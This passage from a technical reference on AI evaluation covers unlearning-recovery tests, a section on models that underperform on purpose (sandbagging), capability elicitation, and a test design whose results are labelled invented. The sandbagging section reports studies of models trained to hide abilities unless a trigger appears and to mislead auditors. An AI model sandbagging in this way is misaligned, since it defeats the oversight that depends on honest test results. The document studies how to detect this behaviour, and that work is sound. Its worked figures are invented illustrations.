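2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

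If the unlearning only suppressed the facts, retraining the model on some of them may bring back the others too. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on 628 questions and tested them on another 157. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, this recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, at settings that kept the model's other abilities largely intact.

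The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model got 80% of four-option questions right, a model that had truly lost the facts would get about 25% right by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. But a recovery rate of 88% is far too high for guessing to explain.

To check that the retraining didn't teach the test facts, Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people answered at most 31.2% correctly after training on the other birth years. On this set, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so they may have removed most of the facts. But the model had learned these birth years only through brief fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such changes are superficial and easy to reverse. If so, tests on newly taught facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

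Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is stricter than their test. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a developer has fully removed this fact, the weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, even if the right answer had been 1949. No method could then recover the year from the weights. The retraining test can't establish this, because a model might hide each fact in a separate place, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. In one trial, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birth years but not others'. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test could still detect hidden facts when the hiding was selective.

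Later studies found similar weaknesses in other unlearning methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and removed facts came back in most versions. The instructions were not about those facts, so the recovery is good evidence that the facts were still in the weights. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) used Deeb and Roger's test and their invented birth years to measure how well unlearning holds up.

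*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions of an unlearning method that, before retraining, leave the model with nearly the same accuracy on the facts targeted for removal. This makes the comparison fairer, because a model that starts lower has more to regain. Accuracy after retraining was lower with the paper's proposed addition to the method, but this does not prove that the model has lost the facts it still gets wrong.

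Accuracy on removed material can also rise because retraining repairs a damaged model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearning method damaged the model Zephyr 7B so badly that it answered only 26% of general questions correctly. Retraining raised its accuracy on the removed material by 17 points, but it also raised its accuracy on the general questions to 55%. Without the general questions, a tester would have missed that retraining had partly repaired the model instead of restoring particular facts. The same evaluation found that the methods that looked best before retraining tended to regain the most accuracy on the removed material afterwards.

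### Models that underperform on purpose

A wrong answer is normally evidence that the model's algorithm did not find the right one. This inference fails if the model works out the right answer but gives a different one. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". By the 1994 definition, a sandbagging model lacks algorithmic knowledge of the answer for the prompt it received, because its output was wrong. But testers usually want to know what the model would do with other prompts, such as those it will receive after release.

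Crude sandbagging is easy to spot. When Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer wrongly, it got only 6.5% of a set of school science questions right. Random guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the model must have been using its knowledge of the correct answers to avoid them.

The same researchers looked for attention heads whose activity became less closely linked to that of related heads when a model sandbagged. Switching off those heads raised a sandbagging Mistral model's accuracy on MMLU from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads gave 22%. Switching off heads gives the model no demonstrations to learn from, so the improvement is stronger evidence that the original weights already held the ability than an improvement after fine-tuning would be.

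A model that imitates a weaker one is much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, imitated a smaller model on some or all of the tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The first team also gave some models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the other team.

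In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. They classified one model in five correctly. They flagged all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the honest models was a copy of a small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. It looked suspicious because the investigators expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The probes had flagged Cedar, but double negatives also set them off, and the investigators didn't trust them.

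In the second phase, the investigators could train the models on correct demonstrations. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but changed their minds about Oak. In total, they judged two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on the one kind of task where it underperformed. Later analysis found that a single demonstration would have raised its score on that task by about 35 percentage points.

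Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions. On noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always replied in the same way, so the demonstration taught the models everything they needed. They could win every game by copying its moves. Even Oak's gain can't all count as hidden ability, since the trigger improved its score by only 13 points.

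Other kinds of training were less useful. Training on a single kind of task often helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it would not expose a model like Oak, which sandbags selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests did not improve the sandbaggers' performance.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples of the test itself, which may remove sandbagging even if nobody can tell whether it was present. The evidence comes from one team of investigators and a few models fine-tuned to sandbag. A model that sandbagged to pursue its own goals might reveal its reasons in its chain of thought, or it might resist the training.

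### What developers' results depend on

Developers publish the results of their tests for dangerous abilities in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A low score is reassuring only if the developers elicited the model's abilities well. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune a model for the dangerous task.

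A helpful-only model is convenient because developers can reuse it for many tests. But the failure of anti-refusal training in the auditing game suggests that removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove sandbagging. Fine-tuning is more likely to expose a hidden ability, but the result depends on the demonstrations. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with Llama 7B weaken the conclusions of such tests, because weak demonstrations often leave a model performing well below its hidden ability.

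To judge a low score, a reader therefore needs to know whether the developer fine-tuned the model for the task, with how many demonstrations, and how good they were. It also helps to know whether the same procedure has recovered a known ability from a password-locked model. If it has not, the low score might only mean that the procedure was too weak.

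## How would one design and score a test of the gap?

A tester who tries enough prompts and budgets will find some that make a model look ignorant and others that make it look capable. To measure the gap fairly, the tester has to choose the budgets and decide what counts as a gap before seeing any results. The following design does this for two-step conclusions like the one about Nikola Tesla and radon. The design is original to this reference, and all its results are invented.

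### Matching each truth with a falsehood

For each of the 60 ages from 30 to 89, the tester finds five people who died at that age, which makes 300 people. Each person appears in one true statement and one false one:

- True: "The element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death is radon."
- False: "The element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death is lead."

Tesla died at 86, the atomic number of radon. Goethe died at 82, the atomic number of lead, so his true statement uses lead and his false one uses radon. Because of these swaps, every element appears five times in true statements and five times in false ones, and a model that simply favours radon gains nothing. The two ages in a swap are never more than five years apart, so that a model can't reject the false element with only a rough idea of how long the person lived.

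The test needs falsehoods. As Fierro and colleagues point out, most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence, so a model's confidence in a statement is informative only when compared with its confidence in the alternatives.

The tester keeps only people whose age at death the model gives correctly, without reasoning, across several wordings of the question. The model must also name the element with each atomic number.

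Because these statements name the element, they test only whether the model can confirm a conclusion, not whether it can find one.

### Rules to fix in advance

Under the ordinary budget, the model must reply at once with "true", "false" or "don't know". The reference procedure lets it write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first. The tester translates the replies as follows:

| Model's reply | Answer of the knowledge algorithm | When it is an error |
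|---|---|---|
| "True" | "Yes" | If the statement is false |
| "False" | "No" | If the statement is true |
| "Don't know", or nothing within the limit | "?" | Never |

A "don't know" counts as "?" rather than "No", which in the 1994 definition means that the agent doesn't know the statement to be true. If the model's training text was accurate and it holds both premises, it implicitly knows whether each statement is true, so a "don't know" means that it failed to work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues excluded responses that they couldn't grade, fewer than 5% of the total, from their scores. Doing so here would inflate the score for a budget that often runs out before the model replies, so a missing reply also counts as "?".

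The tester presents each statement to the model in five wordings. At least four replies of "true" count as "Yes", at least four of "false" count as "No", and anything else counts as "?". Under this rule, a model that answered "true" or "false" by coin toss would score "Yes" on 19% of the statements. If a single "true" were enough, it would score "Yes" on 97%.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the rule for combining replies changes what a test measures. It also warns that companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so testers should use the same provider and settings for both budgets.

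Three further runs check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the last two as part of an earlier method for comparing a model's outputs:

- A control model that can't give the people's ages answers the same statements with both budgets. If it says "Yes" to more truths than falsehoods, something in the wording gives the answer away.
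- In a null test, the original model answers under the ordinary budget a second time, in five new wordings. Any "gap" between the two runs is noise.
- In a positive control, the prompt supplies both premises. If the model still fails without reasoning, it may have misunderstood the format.

The tester then writes down what will count as a gap. With 95% confidence, more than 10% of the truths must get a "Yes" only from the reference procedure. The model must not answer "Yes" to more falsehoods with reasoning than without. For the control model, the 95% interval for the difference between truths and falsehoods must lie within 10 points of zero.

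Choosing the wordings takes trial and error, which the tester should do on people who are not in the final test. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tuning a test on the same items that produce the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, but says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. For this test, 200 extra statements would probably be enough for tuning.

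A smaller gap also takes more statements to detect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates the number needed with a standard formula. If the model says "Yes" to 61% of truths without reasoning, the tester needs about 350 truths for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 points, and about 1,450 for a rise of 5 points. With 300 truths, the tester has the same chance of detecting a rise of about 11 points.

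### How much is each answer worth?

Suppose the model gives these answers:

| Answer | Truths, no reasoning | Falsehoods, no reasoning | Weight for the statement | Truths, with reasoning | Falsehoods, with reasoning | Weight for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 183 (61%) | 33 (11%) | 0.85 | 276 (92%) | 24 (8%) | 0.92 |
| "No" | 48 (16%) | 189 (63%) | 0.20 | 15 (5%) | 267 (89%) | 0.05 |
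| "?" | 69 (23%) | 78 (26%) | 0.47 | 9 (3%) | 9 (3%) | 0.50 |

The weight of evidence for an answer is the rate at which the model gives it to true statements, divided by the sum of its rates for true and false statements. For an immediate "Yes" it is 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.11), or 0.85, and for a "Yes" after reasoning it is 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.08), or 0.92. If the statements are independent, the 95% intervals for sampling error are roughly 0.80 to 0.89 and 0.89 to 0.94.

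Halpern and Pucella restrict their formulas for reliable algorithms to those that always answer "Yes" or "No", because their logic does not distinguish "No" from "?". If we combine those two answers for the immediate replies, the weight is 0.39 ÷ (0.39 + 0.89), or 0.30. Counting them separately is more informative, because an immediate "No" is fairly strong evidence against a statement, while a "?" is almost no evidence either way.

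With reasoning, the model affirms 50% more truths, but the weight of a "Yes" rises by only 0.07. The weight measures how much to trust a "Yes", not how often the model gives one. A cautious model that affirmed 10% of truths and 1% of falsehoods would have a weight of 0.91 but be of little use. The size of the gap therefore needs a separate calculation.

### Comparing the budgets statement by statement

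To find the statements in the testable gap, the tester has to compare the results of the two budgets for each truth:

| | "Yes" with reasoning | No "Yes" with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" without reasoning | 174 | 9 |
| No "Yes" without reasoning | 102 | 15 |

The gap contains 102 truths, or 34%. Subtracting the totals (276 − 183) gives only 93, because nine truths that got a "Yes" without reasoning didn't get one with it. If eight truths in the null test got no "Yes" on the first run but got one on the second, noise of that size could explain only a small part of the 102.

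To check whether the two budgets produce different results, the tester can use McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results. The test considers only the 111 truths on which the results differ. If reasoning made no difference, each of these truths would be equally likely to favor either budget, and the chance of a split as uneven as 102 to 9 would be far below one in a billion.

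The other two conditions also hold. The share of falsehoods the model affirmed fell from 11% to 8%, so it did not affirm more truths simply by agreeing more readily. Suppose the control model, with reasoning, affirms 34% of truths and 32% of falsehoods. The difference is 2 points, plus or minus 7.5, which is within the limit of 10. The tester would make the same check for the control model's immediate replies.

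### How certain is the result?

If the statements are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is 29% to 40% of truths. The net rise of 31 points has a margin of error of 5.9 points if we compare the budgets truth by truth, or 6.3 points if we treat them as two separate samples.

Item-by-item comparison usually helps more than this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores which model solved which problem, but only 2 to 4 points if it compares the models problem by problem and averages several answers to each. Similar models tend to fail on the same problems, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Little cancels out in the invented test, because the two budgets give different results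 for more than a third of the truths.

The larger worry is that the statements are not independent. The statements about the five people who died at 86 all depend on the model's recall of radon. If results for the same element have a correlation of 0.2, the margin for the net rise grows by about a third, to 7.9 points. The gap would still be well above 10%, at roughly 27% to 41%.

The five wordings of a statement are even more alike, so the 3,000 replies for each budget aren't 3,000 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Here the tester would resample whole elements, each with all its people and wordings.

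Adding statements to a test does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. Suppose the share of truths that get a "Yes" typically varies by 3 points from one wording to another. With a single wording, that error stays at 3 points whether the test has 300 truths or 3,000, while the error from the choice of truths falls from 2.8 points to 0.9. With 3,000 truths, a tester who reported only the 0.9 points would greatly understate the total error. Averaging over five wordings reduces the wording error to about 1.3 points.

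Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications where models acted as judges. In the safety application, the choice of judge was the largest source of variation. The invented test avoids that problem because a program can score "true", "false" and "don't know". On MMLU, which also has an answer key, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. The best use of the budget was to add questions first and then wordings. Asking the same question three times in the same words added little, and that design had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best one.

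Whether the tester needs these margins depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim concerns only these 300 truths, the choice of truths adds no error, leaving only noise in the replies. If it concerns two-step conclusions about ages and elements in general, the tester needs the wider interval, which still doesn't cover conclusions about other subjects.

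### Contaminated test items

The test statements may have been in the model's training data. Such contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, and here it would also make the gap look smaller, because a model that has memorised "Tesla and radon" can answer immediately without combining anything. If 10% of the truths had leaked and the model had memorised them all, a true gap of 34% would be measured as about 31%.

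The obvious remedy is to keep the statements private. NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that uses hidden test data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The statements are harder to keep private when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the company that runs it, and some companies keep what users send. The tester should at least use new statements for each new model.

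Only the combination of facts in a new statement has to be unfamiliar, since the model is supposed to know the ages and the atomic numbers. To check for leaks, the tester can write a second set of statements of the same kind, for example using the number of letters in a person's full name instead of the age at death. If the model's immediate answers are much more accurate on the old set, it may have memorised some of them, although the new set could also be harder. The tester should also switch off web search.

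### Can a sample establish soundness?

With reasoning, the model gave 24 false "Yes" answers, so it is unsound. Suppose a better model gives none on 300 false statements. If its true error rate were 1%, its chance of a perfect score would still be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, so the result is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a model judging a million false statements a day would wrongly confirm about 10,000 of them.

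The most common formula for a margin of error fails in this case because it multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, which gives a margin of zero at 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula is also unreliable for small tests with less extreme scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval, an older formula that adjusts for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For no errors in 300, Wilson's interval for the error rate runs from 0 to 1.3%.

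To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need to sample about 3,000 false statements and get no "Yes" answers. Soundness requires an error rate of zero, which no amount of sampling can show. To establish that, the tester would have to prove that the algorithm is correct or check every case.

### When a good average hides a bad class

It is tempting to read 92% and 8% as α and β and to call the model with reasoning (0.92, 0.08)-reliable. But Halpern and Pucella's definition requires both bounds to hold in every state, and the test yields only averages. Suppose the model confuses six rare-earth elements when it starts from their names. Asked for element 66, it answers dysprosium, but asked about dysprosium, it often recalls the wrong number. The same results might then break down like this:

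| Statements about | Truths that get a "Yes" | Falsehoods that get a "Yes" | Weight of a "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six confused elements | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0.33 |
| The other 54 elements | 264 of 270 (98%) | 0 of 270 | 1 |
| All elements | 276 of 300 (92%) | 24 of 300 (8%) | 0.92 |

For the six confused elements, a "Yes" is evidence that the statement is false. The overall weight of 0.92 would badly mislead a user who asks mostly about rare earths.

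Taken literally, the definition is even stricter. If a model always gives the same answer to the same statement, one false "Yes" makes β 1, as it did for the program that called 6,303 prime. Failing to say "Yes" to one true statement makes α 0, so the guaranteed weight of a "Yes" falls to zero. The averages are still useful for estimating how the model will do on a statement drawn at random from the same collection, but they stop applying when users choose their own questions.

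NIST gives a real example of how similar averages can conceal different behaviour. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models gave more consistent answers when asked the same question again, but their scores varied more from question to question. Repeated sampling would therefore correct more errors on the argument task, because a model is more likely to repeat its mistakes on the table task. Researchers at Princeton University evaluated 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs, and likewise argue that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that testers should measure reliability separately.

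A tester can break the results down to look for classes with high error rates, but small groups provide little evidence. Each element appears in only five falsehoods, and a model with a 45% error rate has a 5% chance of getting all five right. If the tester checks all 60 elements at the usual 5% significance level, about three will look bad by chance. *evalci* offers corrections for this, including Holm's method, under which the most extreme of 60 results counts only if its probability under chance is below 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.0008. A better approach is to name a few suspicious groups in advance, such as rare earths or obscure people, and write enough statements about each.

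### What each outcome supports

After both budgets, 15 truths remain that the model never affirmed. The tester might try the other methods on them, such as a cue, a probe or further training. Each result supports a different conclusion and has its own main rival explanation:

| The model gets the statement right | What this supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At once | It has algorithmic knowledge of the statement within the ordinary budget | It guessed, or memorised the conclusion from a leaked test |
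| Only with more computation | It holds the premises but needs further steps to combine them | The longer run gave it more chances to guess, or the short format put it off |
| Only with a cue, such as the person's age | It can do the rest of the work, and recall was the obstacle | The cue supplied a fact the model lacks, or made the answer easy to guess |
| Only through an outside reader, such as a probe | Its internal states contain usable information about the answer | The probe worked out the answer itself, or detected some related property |
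| Only after training | The original weights already held most of the ability, if the training taught little | The training taught the model the answer or the method |
| Never | None of these procedures can get the answer from this model | The procedures were too weak, or the model underperformed on purpose |

The more procedures the tester tries, the more likely one is to succeed by luck. A procedure that produces a "Yes" for 8% of statements, whether or not they are true, has a 71% chance of "recovering" at least one of the 15 remaining truths. So the tester has to put matched falsehoods through every procedure too, and count a recovery as evidence only if truths get a "Yes" clearly more often than falsehoods do. With only 15 truths left, that comparison will rarely be decisive, so a tester interested in cues or probes should begin with a larger set of truths that the model misses.
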